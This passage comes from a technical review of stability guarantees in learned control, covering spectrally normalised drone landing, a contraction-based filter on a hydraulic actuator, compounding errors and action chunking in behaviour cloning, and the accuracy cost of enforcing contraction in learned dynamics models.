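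That argument combines the velocity error and the position error into one quantity, s = (velocity error) + Λ(position error). If the controller cancelled the ground force perfectly, s would decay exponentially at a rate set by the feedback gain K divided by the drone's mass. With a network error of at most ε_m, Shi and colleagues prove that s converges exponentially to a ball of radius

ε_m / (K − L_aρ)

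where L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant and ρ limits how fast the motor commands change. Dividing by Λ gives the position error. With a force error of 1 newton, K = 5, L_aρ = 1 and Λ = 2, the drone ends up within 12.5 centimetres of its target.

The proof assumes that the commands change by at most ρ‖s‖ per step. Under this assumption they cannot change while tracking is perfect, but a descending drone has to adjust its thrust even then. The paper's informal justification supports a weaker assumption, that the change stays below some small constant c. The proof still works with this assumption, and the radius becomes (ε_m + L_a c)/K.

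Spectral normalisation bounds the network's slope but not the model error ε_m, because the error also depends on the slope of the real force. If the force jumps at the edge of a table, any continuous network has a worst-case error there of at least half the jump.

In flight, a baseline controller without the network could not land the drone, which stopped about 13 centimetres above the ground. Neural Lander landed it with no height error and cut sideways drift by up to 90 per cent. On an elliptical path that passed close over a table, the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres, but this required new data and a new network that also took the horizontal position as input.

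Shi and colleagues also flew the drone with a network trained without spectral normalisation, whose unexpected outputs could crash the drone. The normalised network gave smoother predictions for descents at 1 to 2 metres per second, which the training data did not include. This is good evidence for limiting the slope of a network in a feedback loop. In these flights, they did not measure ε_m or check whether the drone stayed inside a computed ball.

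### A filter on a hydraulic actuator

Hydraulic cylinders produce large forces, so exploration during training can damage them. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator*, Maitan, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on real hardware with a learned metric as a safeguard. The policy adjusted the two gains of an existing force controller. At each step, a filter found the smallest correction to the valve current that satisfied the contraction inequality.

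The metric was trained on trajectories simulated with a learned model of the actuator, some under stable controllers and some under unstable ones. The loss pushes the contraction expression below zero on the stable trajectories and above zero on the unstable ones. This trains the metric to distinguish the two, so it is closer to an instability detector than to a certificate.

The filter also enforces the inequality only in the direction of the force error, one of the eight directions of the state space. This is much weaker than contraction. The matrix with rows (−1, 20) and (0, −1) from the section on training penalties passes the test in its first direction, even though deviations that start in the second direction can grow.

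On the test bench, Maitan and colleagues gave the controller random gains, many of them with the wrong sign. The system became unstable without the filter and remained stable with it. The average correction was 0.3 per cent of the maximum output. They report that the inequality was "verified" at 74.75 per cent of time steps before filtering and 37.50 per cent after. These figures must count violations, since the figure for the known stable controller was 0.14 per cent. On that reading, the inequality still failed at more than a third of the steps after filtering, although the actuator remained stable.

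The filter could not prevent instability at proportional gains above 100. Maitan and colleagues suspect the cause was either sensor noise, which was scarce in the metric's training data, or the filter's 100 Hz update rate, so they lowered the maximum gains for training the policy.

They then compared the policy trained on hardware with one trained only in the learned model and with fixed gains. The table gives the force error in newtons for a reference force that oscillates with an amplitude of 300 newtons:

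| Frequency | Trained on hardware | Trained in the model | Fixed gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 5.5 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 Hz | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| 1.5 Hz | 8.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| 2 Hz | 11.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

The learned model's prediction errors were mostly more than a hundred times smaller than the physics formula's. The policy trained in the learned model still did no better than fixed gains on the real actuator, and did worse at three of the four frequencies. After further training on the hardware, the policy beat fixed gains at 1, 1.5 and 2 Hz, but its error at 0.5 Hz was still much larger than with fixed gains. In practice, the filter helped by reducing the oscillations that occur during such training.

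## Does a stable environment protect an imitating policy?

Many robots are stable even without a learned policy. For example, an arm whose low-level controller tracks position commands settles after a push even if the commands never change. If the system also contracts under the expert, one might expect a cloned policy to be safe, because its errors act as small disturbances whose effects fade.

A stable environment may not protect a clone, because training limits the discrepancy between its actions and the expert's only at the expert's states. The clone in effect runs the expert's closed loop with this discrepancy as a disturbance. By the tube argument, if the discrepancy never exceeds d, the clone stays within Cd/(1 − ρ) of the expert, where C and ρ are the constants of incremental input-to-state stability. But under covariate shift the clone reaches other states, where it may respond to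 a deviation in a way that enlarges it. The disturbance then grows along with the deviation.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a condition that does suffice. If the real system under the learned policy is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable, and the learned policy has Lipschitz constant L, then the extra cost when the clone runs alone is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times its training error, however many steps it runs. For C = 1, L = 1 and ρ = 0.9 the factor is 30. Their main result is that a stable system and a stable expert do not ensure this condition, even when the training error is tiny.

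### Two systems that look the same in the demonstrations

The proof starts from a pair of linear systems with two state variables and two actions. With the paper's free parameter set to 0.2, the first is

x₁ → 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ and x₂ → −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₂

and the second is

x₁ → −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁ and x₂ → 0.6x₂ + u₂

Both systems are stable with the actions held at zero. In the first, x₁ would grow by a fifth at each step on its own, but it pushes x₂ down, and x₂ feeds back into x₁ and keeps it from growing without bound.

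The first system's expert uses u₁ = −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ and u₂ = 0.3x₁, and the second system's expert uses u₁ = 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂ and u₂ = 0. Each system, under its own expert, sends x₁ to zero in one step and multiplies x₂ by 0.6. If the demonstrations start with x₁ = 0, then x₁ stays at zero, both experts apply u₁ = −0.3x₂, and the recordings are identical. They don't show how either expert would respond to a nonzero x₁.

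A learner that fits these data copies the term −0.3x₂, which cancels the feedback that kept the first system in check. It must now choose its own response to x₁. Call this response a, so that u₁ = ax₁ − 0.3x₂. At each step x₁ is then multiplied by 1.2 + a in the first system and by a − 0.95 in the second:

| Learner's response a | Growth per step, first system | Growth per step, second system |
|---|---|---|
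| −1.2 (the first expert's) | 0 | 2.15 |
| −0.125 | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 (the second expert's) | 2.15 | 0 |

The first system is stable only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges do not overlap, so every policy that fits the data destabilises at least one of the two systems. The best compromise, −0.125, lets errors grow by 7.5 per cent per step in both. At that rate, an error of 0.0001 reaches 1 in about 127 steps.

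So far nothing pushes x₁ away from zero. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half of the demonstrations in a second region, where the expert must cancel an unknown nonlinear function of the state. The expert cancels it exactly and lands at zero. The learner must estimate the function from examples, so it lands slightly off zero in x₁, the one direction in which it has no data. The function must be nonlinear because a learner could recover a linear one exactly from a few noise-free demonstrations.

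Training on the cloning loss alone therefore cannot ensure that the clone's closed loop contracts as the expert's does. The expert's closed loop contracts because of how the expert responds to deviations, and good demonstrations may contain no deviations. Methods such as Stable-BC and DeCIL add to the cloning loss for this reason.

### The exact conditions

The theorem concerns what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies. Such a policy depends only on the current state, and its average action has Lipschitz constant L and a second derivative of at most M. Any randomness it adds must be independent of the state. Smooth deterministic networks qualify, as do policies that add Gaussian noise of fixed size.

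Let n be the number of demonstrations, H the number of steps, and εₙ = n^(−s/k) for chosen whole numbers k and s ≥ 2. There is a family of problems with k + 2 state variables and as many actions. Every system and every expert in it is deterministic, smooth and Lipschitz, and every system is exponentially incrementally stable both alone and under its expert. The constants do not depend on H. For this family, some algorithm that returns simple policies achieves a training error of order εₙ. Yet for every algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a problem in the family on which the extra cost of running the policy is at least a constant times

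min(1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The cap appears because a policy can avoid the instability by deliberately departing from the expert. The penalty for departing falls as the policy is allowed to be steeper or more sharply curved.

The result holds however the learner uses the demonstrations, including behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, and offline reinforcement learning with a known cost function. It relies on the learner not knowing the dynamics. A learner that knew them could search only among policies that stabilise the system, although the search might be slow.

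For more general random policies with smooth averages, they prove a weaker version in which the error grows exponentially only up to a threshold. This threshold shrinks as the data increase, but more slowly than εₙ.

In experiments on the construction, an ordinary cloned network's validation loss fell during training while its closed-loop cost rose. Taking random actions or no action gave larger errors at first, but these errors did not grow exponentially because the system is stable if left alone. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time improved them further.

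The three restrictions on simple policies are all needed. Suppose a single state variable evolves as xₜ₊₁ = ±1.2xₜ + uₜ, and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that alternates between u = −1.2x and u = 1.2x sends the state to zero within two steps, after growing it by at most a factor of 2.4, but this policy depends on time as well as the state. A policy that picks one of the two responses at random at each step also works with high probability, but its randomness depends on the state. Neither policy would be practical for flying a drone.

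### Unstable systems, and data that spread out

If the system is unstable when left alone, no such trick helps in general. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which each system is stable under its expert, yet any algorithm, including one that returns discontinuous, random or history-dependent policies, has an extra cost of at least a constant times

min(2ᴴ εₙ, 1)

on some problem. This requires enough state variables for the learner's ignorance to matter: H can be at most half of e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables. A horizon of 50 steps thus needs 37 of them.

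There is also a positive result, which does not require the system to be stable on its own. It assumes that the expert's states after the first step have a probability density that varies smoothly over a convex region, with few states near the region's edge. It also assumes that the expert's closed loop is incrementally stable, that the expert and learned policies are smooth, bounded and deterministic, and that the training error is below a threshold. Plain behaviour cloning then has an extra cost of at most a constant times H times the training error, plus a term for the states near the edge. The constant grows with the number of state variables.

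In the two-system example, the expert's states lie on a line, so they have no density in the plane. If they were spread around that line, the data would include nonzero values of x₁ and would reveal the expert's response a.

### Why discrete actions are easier

When the actions are discrete, such as moves in a board game, errors grow much more slowly. Suppose the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε at each of the expert's states. The two trajectories are identical until the first mistake. The probability of any mistake in H steps is at most Hε, and a mistake adds at most H to the total cost if the cost of each step is at most 1. The expected extra cost is therefore at most H²ε. Simchowitz and colleagues credit this argument to 2010 work by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. With 100 steps and ε = 0.0001, the expected extra cost is at most 1 out of a possible 100.

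With continuous actions, the learner's action almost never equals the expert's exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function with Lipschitz constant 1 from n noise-free samples between 0 and 1. The error can be as small as about 1/n, but the expected share of points with some error is 100 per cent. The bound H²ε then has ε = 1 and gives no useful guarantee. Rounding the actions to a grid restores exact matches but adds a rounding error, which can itself compound exponentially.

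### Acting without looking

Action chunking is the open-loop execution of several predicted actions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that it removes the exponential growth if the system is stable when left alone. In that case, bad feedback causes the instability, and a chunk gives the system time to settle before the next feedback arrives.

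In the two-system example, suppose the learner has adopted the first expert's response, but the real system is the second. With feedback at every step, x₁ is multiplied by −2.15 each time. Now suppose the learner instead plans a chunk of actions by simulating the first system from x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Its first action is wrong for the real system, but it takes the simulated state to zero, so all remaining actions in the chunk are zero. The real x₁ jumps to −2.15 and then shrinks by about 5 per cent per step on its own. After 17 steps it is below its starting size, and after 30 steps it is about half. Chunks of 17 or more actions therefore make the closed loop stable even though the learner simulates the wrong system, but they don't remove the initial jump.

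The general result has the same form. Zhang and colleagues describe a chunked policy as one that runs inside some simulated dynamics. If the policy stabilises these dynamics and the real system is stable on its own, then the policy also stabilises the real system, provided the chunk is long enough, even if the simulated dynamics do not resemble the real ones.

A short calculation shows how long is long enough. Let two runs start a distance g apart. The real system alone shrinks this gap to at most Cρˡg after l steps. The planned actions differ by at most LCρᵏ⁻¹g at step k, because the simulated gap also shrinks, and adding up their effects gives l LC²ρˡ⁻¹g. The gap at the end of the chunk is therefore at most

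(Cρˡ + l LC²ρˡ⁻¹) g

For C = L = 1, the factor in brackets falls below 1 at 3 steps if ρ = 0.5 and at 35 steps if ρ = 0.9. With long enough chunks, the squared error of the whole trajectory is at most the squared training error times a constant that does not depend on the horizon.

The theorem assumes that the learned policy stabilises its simulated dynamics, which ordinary training does not ensure. It also requires the policy to execute the chunk, because a policy that predicts many actions but executes only the first still uses feedback at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a precise simulated assembly task, with 100 demonstrations from a deterministic expert that saw the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while predicting longer chunks had only a slight effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable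 without feedback, naive chunking performed very badly.

### Is stability the reason chunking works in practice?

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz et al., 2026) analyses a setting without contraction. The dynamics and the policies all have Lipschitz constant 1, so a gap between two states never grows if both receive the same actions, but a policy can widen it by acting differently in each. If the policy chooses one action at a time, a gap g can produce an action gap of g, and the next gap can be 2g. Over H steps this allows growth by a factor of 2ᴴ, and some problems provably reach that order. In a chunk of k actions, all the actions come from the observation at the start, so each step adds at most g and the gap at the end is at most (k + 1)g. Over H steps the gap grows by a factor of at most (k + 1)^(H/k).

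For 100 steps, this is about 10³⁰ with single actions, 26 billion with chunks of 10, and 2,601 with chunks of 50. Without contraction, chunking greatly reduces the bound but leaves it too large to be useful for most purposes.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same upper bound for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on the observation from k steps earlier. Earlier states have had less time to drift from the demonstrations. This suggested a test, because a delayed policy doesn't shorten the effective horizon. They trained diffusion policies on simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best chunk length or delay:

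| Task | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunking or better. On Tool Hang it did much worse, but drawing a new random delay at each step closed most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to averaging, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different past observations. Human habits also matter. On Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current one did, partly because people pause before changing direction, and a policy that sees only the current state cannot tell how long the pause has lasted.

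*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* replaced the human demonstrator in four simulated tasks with one that reacted only to recent states, and executing one action at a time became the best or nearly the best choice. Adding pauses and hidden plans to such a demonstrator on one of the tasks made longer chunks of actions best again. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that saw 12 to 20 past frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in 93.2 per cent of trials, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best policy that saw two frames.

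The paper suggests two possible reasons why Zhang and colleagues found a benefit on Tool Hang. One is that they used few demonstrations. The other is that their expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and keeping only its successes made its behaviour seem to depend on the past. Both are plausible. The lower bound describes the worst case for directions without data, and a few hundred varied demonstrations probably cover most of the directions that matter in these tasks. Chunking can stabilise a policy, but that is probably not the main reason it helps on these tasks.

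### Showing the learner how the expert recovers

Other methods supply the missing information that chunking works around. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the machine executes them, but record the actions the expert intended. In the two-system example, this noise would push x₁ away from zero, and the next recorded action would show whether the expert responds with −1.2x₁ or 0.95x₁.

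The noise doesn't have to explore every direction. A cloned policy's errors enter the system through its actions, just as the noise does, so the noise moves the state most in the directions in which errors grow most. The theorem requires a smooth system, smooth policies and a stable expert closed loop, but not a system that is stable alone. With half of the demonstrations noisy and half clean, the squared trajectory error is at most a constant times

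(T/σ²) × (squared training error)

where T is the number of steps and σ the size of the noise. The noise can be as large as the smoothness allows. Training on noisy demonstrations alone is worse, because noise shifts the trajectories of a nonlinear system away from the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which this causes an error of order σ⁴ that more data of the same kind is very unlikely to remove.

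On HalfCheetah, noise that changed each action by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1 improved the clone when the recorded actions left out the noise, but made it fail badly when they included it. The method performed about as well as DAgger with a single round of data collection that didn't run the learned policy. The paper acknowledges that random jolts may be impractical when a person is guiding a dexterous robot hand.

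### Matching the expert's derivatives

*TaSIL* (Pfrommer, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds the missing information to the loss by penalising differences between the two policies' derivatives, up to a chosen order, as well as differences between their actions, along the expert's trajectories.

They first prove that the clone stays within ε of the expert if the two policies differ by at most a certain amount everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the expert's trajectory. For an exponentially stable expert loop, that amount is ε(1 − ρ)/C. Let e₀ be the largest difference in action on the trajectory and e₁ the largest difference in slope. Ignoring curvature, the policies differ by at most e₀ + e₁ε inside the tube, so the condition holds when

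ε = e₀ / ((1 − ρ)/C − e₁)

With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and e₀ = 0.01, the tube has radius 0.1 if the slopes match exactly and 0.2 if they differ by 0.05. If they differ by 0.1, there is no bound, however small e₀ is. The radius depends on the slope difference as in the previous section, with the policy's error in place of the model's. Behaviour cloning reduces e₀ but does not control e₁ in directions the data do not cover.

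Pfrommer and colleagues also identify experts for which plain behaviour cloning is enough. For these experts, the effect of a small disturbance on the closed loop must shrink faster than the disturbance itself, for example with its square. A contracting linear system does not qualify, because halving the disturbance only halves its effect. Experts that recover less well require higher-order derivatives.

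If the policy class contains the expert, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. On simulated robots, adding the new loss terms improved behaviour cloning, DAgger and DART, with significant gains on hard tasks where plain cloning failed. The expert's derivatives can be hard to obtain in practice. A neural network expert can supply them, and the paper offers an approximation from small differences in the expert's actions, but they can't be recorded directly from a human demonstrator.

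A later paper on the same idea, *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026), bounds the clone's deviation after time t by its action error along the expert's path, multiplied by

(L_a/β)(e^(βt) − 1)

where L_a and β are constants. Matching first derivatives tightens the bound on the action error, but the multiplier still grows exponentially for positive β. With both constants equal to 1, it is 147 after five time units. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that derivative matching addresses only the shift in states that the policy itself causes, and develops a version intended to be robust to other shifts as well.

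### A stabilising controller under the policy

Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, take the missing information from a model of the dynamics. Their policy outputs a short sequence of small feedback controllers instead of a sequence of actions. Each has the form

u = ū + K(x − x̄)

where x̄ and ū are a planned state and action, and the matrix K determines how to correct deviations. Engineers compute K for every recorded state from a model of the system, so that the machine returns to the demonstrated path after a small push. A diffusion model then learns to generate x̄, ū and K together.

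This removes the assumption that the expert's own closed loop contracts. Trajectories converge only towards the path the policy has chosen, and that choice can be random, so the policy can copy demonstrators who pass an obstacle on different sides.

The guarantee requires that the probabilities of the available controller sequences change little between nearby observations. Block and colleagues ensure this by adding Gaussian noise to the observations both in training and when the policy runs. If the policy observes one state variable and the noise has standard deviation 0.1, two observations 0.01 apart lead to probabilities that differ by at most 5 percentage points. Under these conditions, the probability that the clone is more than a given distance from the expert at any particular time grows at most linearly with the number of chunks.

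The experiments used a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with 1, 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations and five training runs per setting. Policies that generated feedback matrices did much better at every noise level and every number of demonstrations. With enough noise, a policy trained on one demonstration outperformed a policy trained on ten without feedback matrices or noise, although its results varied a lot between runs.

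The comparison isn't entirely even, because the matrices contain information about the dynamics that ordinary cloning lacks. They also increase the output at each step, from two numbers to 20 for a system with six state variables and two actions. Computing K requires smooth dynamics, and Block and colleagues describe stabilising systems with contact as an open challenge. In much of robot manipulation, position control already serves as the lower controller.

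## What does enforced stability cost in accuracy and performance?

Limiting how much a network can stretch distances between inputs also limits which functions it can represent. If the machine or the task needs more stretching than the limit allows, some error remains even with unlimited data.

### The accuracy floor

Suppose the true map f sends two states x and y, a distance d apart, to outputs Kd apart, and the model f̂ has a Lipschitz constant k smaller than K. By the triangle inequality,

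Kd ≤ ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ + ‖f̂(x) − f̂(y)‖ + ‖f̂(y) − f(y)‖

The middle distance is at most kd. The other two are the model's one-step errors at x and y, so these errors add up to at least (K − k)d. At one of the two states, the error is therefore at least

(K − k)d/2

The average of the two errors is at least this large, so the floor also affects a loss averaged over the data. For example, if the true map is 1.2x on the interval from −1 to 1 and the model's Lipschitz constant is capped at k = 0.9, the two ends are 2 apart and the floor is 0.3. The model 0.9x has exactly this error at each end.

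The error floor makes the rollout guarantee for a contracting model much less useful. The bound ε/(1 − k) doesn't grow with the horizon, but here it is 0.3/0.1 = 3, on an interval only 2 wide. In general, if two states start a distance d apart and the true system doesn't bring them closer (K ≥ 1), the bound is at least d/2. On an interval of length d, always predicting the midpoint already guarantees an error of at most d/2.

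How much this matters depends on both K and the distance d. A ripple of height 0.01 can be very steep, but a smooth model that ignores it is wrong by at most 0.01. At a jump, Kd equals the size of the jump no matter how small d is, so the lower bound on the error is half the jump. This happens with Neural Lander's network at the edge of a table.

The error floor also depends on the metric. In the Euclidean distance, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has K = 2.12, so a model capped at 0.9 has an error floor of 0.61d. If the second coordinate counts ten times as much, K falls to 0.61 and the same cap no longer imposes a floor. Learning the metric together with the model can therefore remove the floor, but only if the true system contracts in some metric. If it doesn't, the trade-off that Asadi and colleagues found with their weight caps remains.

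### What a contracting model cannot do

Consider an autonomous model, meaning one that follows a fixed rule with no outside input. Each step of a rollout is itself a gap between two trajectories, since the trajectory that starts at x₁ is the one that starts at x₀, one step ahead. So if the model contracts by a factor ρ,

‖xₜ₊₂ − xₜ₊₁‖ = ‖f̂(xₜ₊₁) − f̂(xₜ)‖ ≤ ρ ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖

Each step is at most ρ < 1 times as long as the one before, so all motion in the model dies out. The whole path is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times as long as the first step. With ρ = 0.9 and a first step of 5 centimetres, the model's state travels at most 50 centimetres.

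A contracting model cannot represent self-sustained cycles, such as a walking gait or the regular shedding of vortices behind a cylinder. It also cannot represent a frictionless pendulum, because two swings with different energies must stay apart forever. Chaos is impossible because the Lyapunov exponent of a contracting map is at most ln ρ, which is negative. The model also has only one equilibrium, as the section on contraction showed, so it cannot represent a robot that may finish at either of two goals.

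Contraction also limits memory. A recurrent network that must remember which of two buttons someone pressed has to keep two internal states apart. If each step multiplies the Euclidean distance between them by 0.9, less than 1 per cent of that distance is left after 44 steps.

One partial way around these limits is to supply the motion from outside, since a contracting controller can follow a moving reference, such as a gait from a planner. Giving the model a different input for each goal works the same way. But the reference follows a clock, so if someone holds a walking robot back for half a second, the controller tries to catch up instead of continuing from where the robot is.

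Another option, transverse contraction, requires trajectories to approach a path but not each other along it. One example, in polar coordinates, has a radius that obeys ṙ = r − r³ and an angle that increases at a constant speed. Near the circle r = 1, gaps in the radius shrink at a rate of about 2, while gaps in the angle stay the same. Every trajectory that doesn't start at the centre approaches the circle, so the cycle is stable, but nothing corrects timing errors. A learned model whose cycle takes 1 per cent too long is half a cycle behind after 50 cycles, even if it never leaves the circle.

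A model can also contract in some regions but not others. The system ẋ = x − x³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1. For x above 0.8, the slope of x − x³ is below −0.92 and no trajectory leaves the region, so trajectories there converge to 1 at a rate of at least 0.92. Trajectories below −0.8 converge to −1 in the same way. The system has to expand around zero because states on either side converge to different equilibria, so a contraction guarantee can't cover that region.

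### Rollouts that collapse unintentionally

A model can contract even when no constraint enforces it. The experiments in *LeHami* use simulated video of five mechanical systems: a pendulum, a pendulum driven by recorded torques, a mass on a spring, two orbiting bodies, and a cart with a swinging pole. All but the driven pendulum conserve energy. In systems like these, a small cloud of starting states, each a position and a momentum, may stretch and shear, but its volume stays constant, whereas a contracting model shrinks it.

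An ordinary predictor can contract slightly without noticeably raising its training loss. The models train on eight-step rollouts, and shrinking by 1 per cent per step leaves 92 per cent of the gap between two trajectories after eight steps but only about 60 per cent after 50. Squared-error training also favours shrinkage when the input doesn't fully determine the next state, because the best prediction is then an average, which merges distinct outcomes.

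The paper measures the collapse with four ratios, each of which compares the rollout with the encoded true frames at the same step. A ratio of 1 is correct, and lower values mean contraction. They are:

- the distance between rollouts from different starting frames
- the size, per dimension, of a small patch of neighbouring states
- the spread of all rollout states around their average
- the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the states vary in

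| System and steps | Predictor | Distance | Patch | Spread | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 30 | Ordinary network | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| | Transformer | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| | Volume-preserving | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| Mass on a spring, 50 | Ordinary network | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| | Transformer | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| | Volume-preserving | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.57 |
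| Two bodies, 70 | Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Transformer | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| | Volume-preserving | 1.50 | 0.94 | 1.59 | 0.83 |

All three predictors receive the same latent state. A distance ratio of 0.73 after 50 steps means the distance shrank by only about 0.6 per cent per step on average.

The volume-preserving predictor, the paper's own proposal, learns an energy function and moves the latent state with a numerical method that keeps volume constant for any weights. It had the lowest position error of the three predictors on four of the five systems at the longest horizon. On the pendulum, its angle error after 30 steps was 0.46 radians, against 1.15 for the ordinary network and 1.07 for the transformer. Those two were hardly better than always predicting the average, which gave an error of 1.20.

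Avoiding collapse doesn't make a model accurate. On the two-body system, the volume-preserving predictor had the largest position error, 0.42 against 0.15 for the ordinary network, whose rollouts had contracted. Preserving volume doesn't determine how fast errors grow, and even a predictor with random weights preserves it. A system with strong friction also contracts, so a volume-preserving model of the same dimension can't follow it. In planning tests on the driven pendulum, a conventional latent model reached the target angle in up to 80 per cent of trials, against 48 per cent for the volume-preserving one.

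### A small Jacobian and a correct one

Nie and Suzuki (2026), in *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability*, deliberately pushed a model towards contraction. Their networks predict how a fluid's velocity changes on a grid. One test used Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional flow in which steep fronts (shocks) form. They argue that a uniform limit on the Jacobian blurs these fronts, so they let the network learn a tolerance s₂ for each location. The loss at each location is

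½e^(−s₁)(error)² + ½e^(−s₂)‖J‖² + ½(s₁ + s₂)

where J is the local Jacobian, and s₁, a single number in practice, weights the prediction error. For a given J, the best tolerance is s₂ = ln ‖J‖², and the terms that involve J then come to ½ + ln ‖J‖. Halving the Jacobian therefore saves 0.69 whether its norm starts at 10 or at 0.1. With a squared penalty, nearly all the pressure would fall on the steep places. The logarithm relieves them, but it also never stops rewarding a smaller Jacobian in the smooth ones.

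They compared this method with a uniform Jacobian penalty, spectral normalisation and no constraint. The table gives relative errors in per cent. The one-step errors are for fluids with lower viscosity than in training and for starting states with finer ripples, and the rollout errors are for a flow with a shock:

| Constraint | One step, low viscosity | One step, fine ripples | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
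|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | 2.7 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 30.3 |
| Uniform penalty | 3.1 | 15.5 | 7.6 | 12.3 | 20.3 |
| Adaptive penalty | 3.6 | 16.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 14.9 |

Both Jacobian penalties made long rollouts more accurate but made one-step predictions in these unfamiliar conditions three to four times worse. Nie and Suzuki call the one-step loss slight, which seems to understate it. Spectral normalisation gave the worst rollouts, so a stricter limit doesn't guarantee more accurate ones.

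The adaptive model's reported spectral radius is about 0.35, much smaller than the true value, which is at least 1. Burgers' equation with periodic boundaries conserves the average velocity, so a change in the average persists forever, and the true one-step Jacobian must have an eigenvalue of 1.

Their other test was the flow past a cylinder, in which vortices form in a regular cycle. They trained on slower flows (Reynolds numbers of 100 to 300) and tested at 400. Used alone, the adaptive penalty eventually "freezes" the flow and its kinetic energy dies away, as one would expect of a model close to contraction. When they combined the penalty with training on five-step rollouts, the relative error after 200 steps was 0.106. It was 0.707 with five-step training alone, 0.431 with spectral normalisation added to five-step training, and 0.374 with ten-step training. So the penalty helped a lot,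 but only together with rollout training, which forced the model to keep the flow moving.

Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, explain why a small Jacobian is not enough. Let the true system be ẋ = F(x) and the model ẋ = F̂(x), with Jacobians J and Ĵ, and let e = F − F̂ be the model's error. Start both from the same state and take two steps of length Δt, each along the current rate of change. The gap is then approximately

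2Δt e + Δt² [(J − Ĵ)F + Ĵe]

The term Ĵe describes how the model amplifies its own error, and penalizing the size of Ĵ reduces this term. The term (J − Ĵ)F measures how wrong the model's Jacobian is in the direction the system moves, and the same penalty can increase it. For a frictionless spring, with ṗ = v and v̇ = −p, shrinking every entry of the Jacobian by a tenth slows the oscillation by a tenth. After five true cycles, the model is half a cycle behind.

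The spring is a continuous-time model, and as the first section showed, a small Lipschitz constant doesn't make such a model contract. Shrinking its Jacobian even slows any convergence it reproduces from the true system.

Janvier and Meunier therefore penalise (J − Ĵ)F itself, which they call Jacobian matching. If F is unknown, they estimate the true acceleration from three successive recorded states and compare it with the change in the model's output between two of them. A variant matches the accelerations JF and ĴF̂. They tested the methods on a rotating rigid body, training on five-step pieces of 15-second trajectories and then simulating 800 seconds. The size penalty did worst, and acceleration matching had the lowest trajectory error, lower even than that of a model trained on longer rollouts.

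These results come from one training run per method, and the size penalty may have done poorly partly because its weight was hard to tune on such short pieces. Jacobian matching constrains Ĵ only along the direction of motion. Whether neighbouring trajectories converge depends on the other directions too, so the method doesn't certify stability.

Other work only assumes contraction. Chen and Deng (2026), in *Latent Generative Solvers for Generalizable Long-Term Physics Simulation*, trained one model on 16 physical systems and bounded its rollout error by B/(1 − ρ), where B is the largest one-step deviation. The bound assumes that the ideal transition, which the network approximates, contracts by a factor ρ below 1. They trained with noise on the inputs, and raising the maximum noise level reduced the ten-step error from 23.5 to 18.3 per cent. They state that this sweep neither measures ρ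 nor verifies the assumption, so contraction may not be the reason for the improvement.

### Chaotic systems

A model of a chaotic system must stretch distances on average, as the system does. The map x → 4x(1 − x) has a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, and a network needs a Lipschitz constant of at least 2 to reproduce it. A constant of exactly 2 still leaves a large error. The map sends 0 and 0.25 to 0 and 0.75, which stretches the distance between them by a factor of 3. The network can stretch it by at most a factor of 2, so its error is at least 0.125 at one of the two points.

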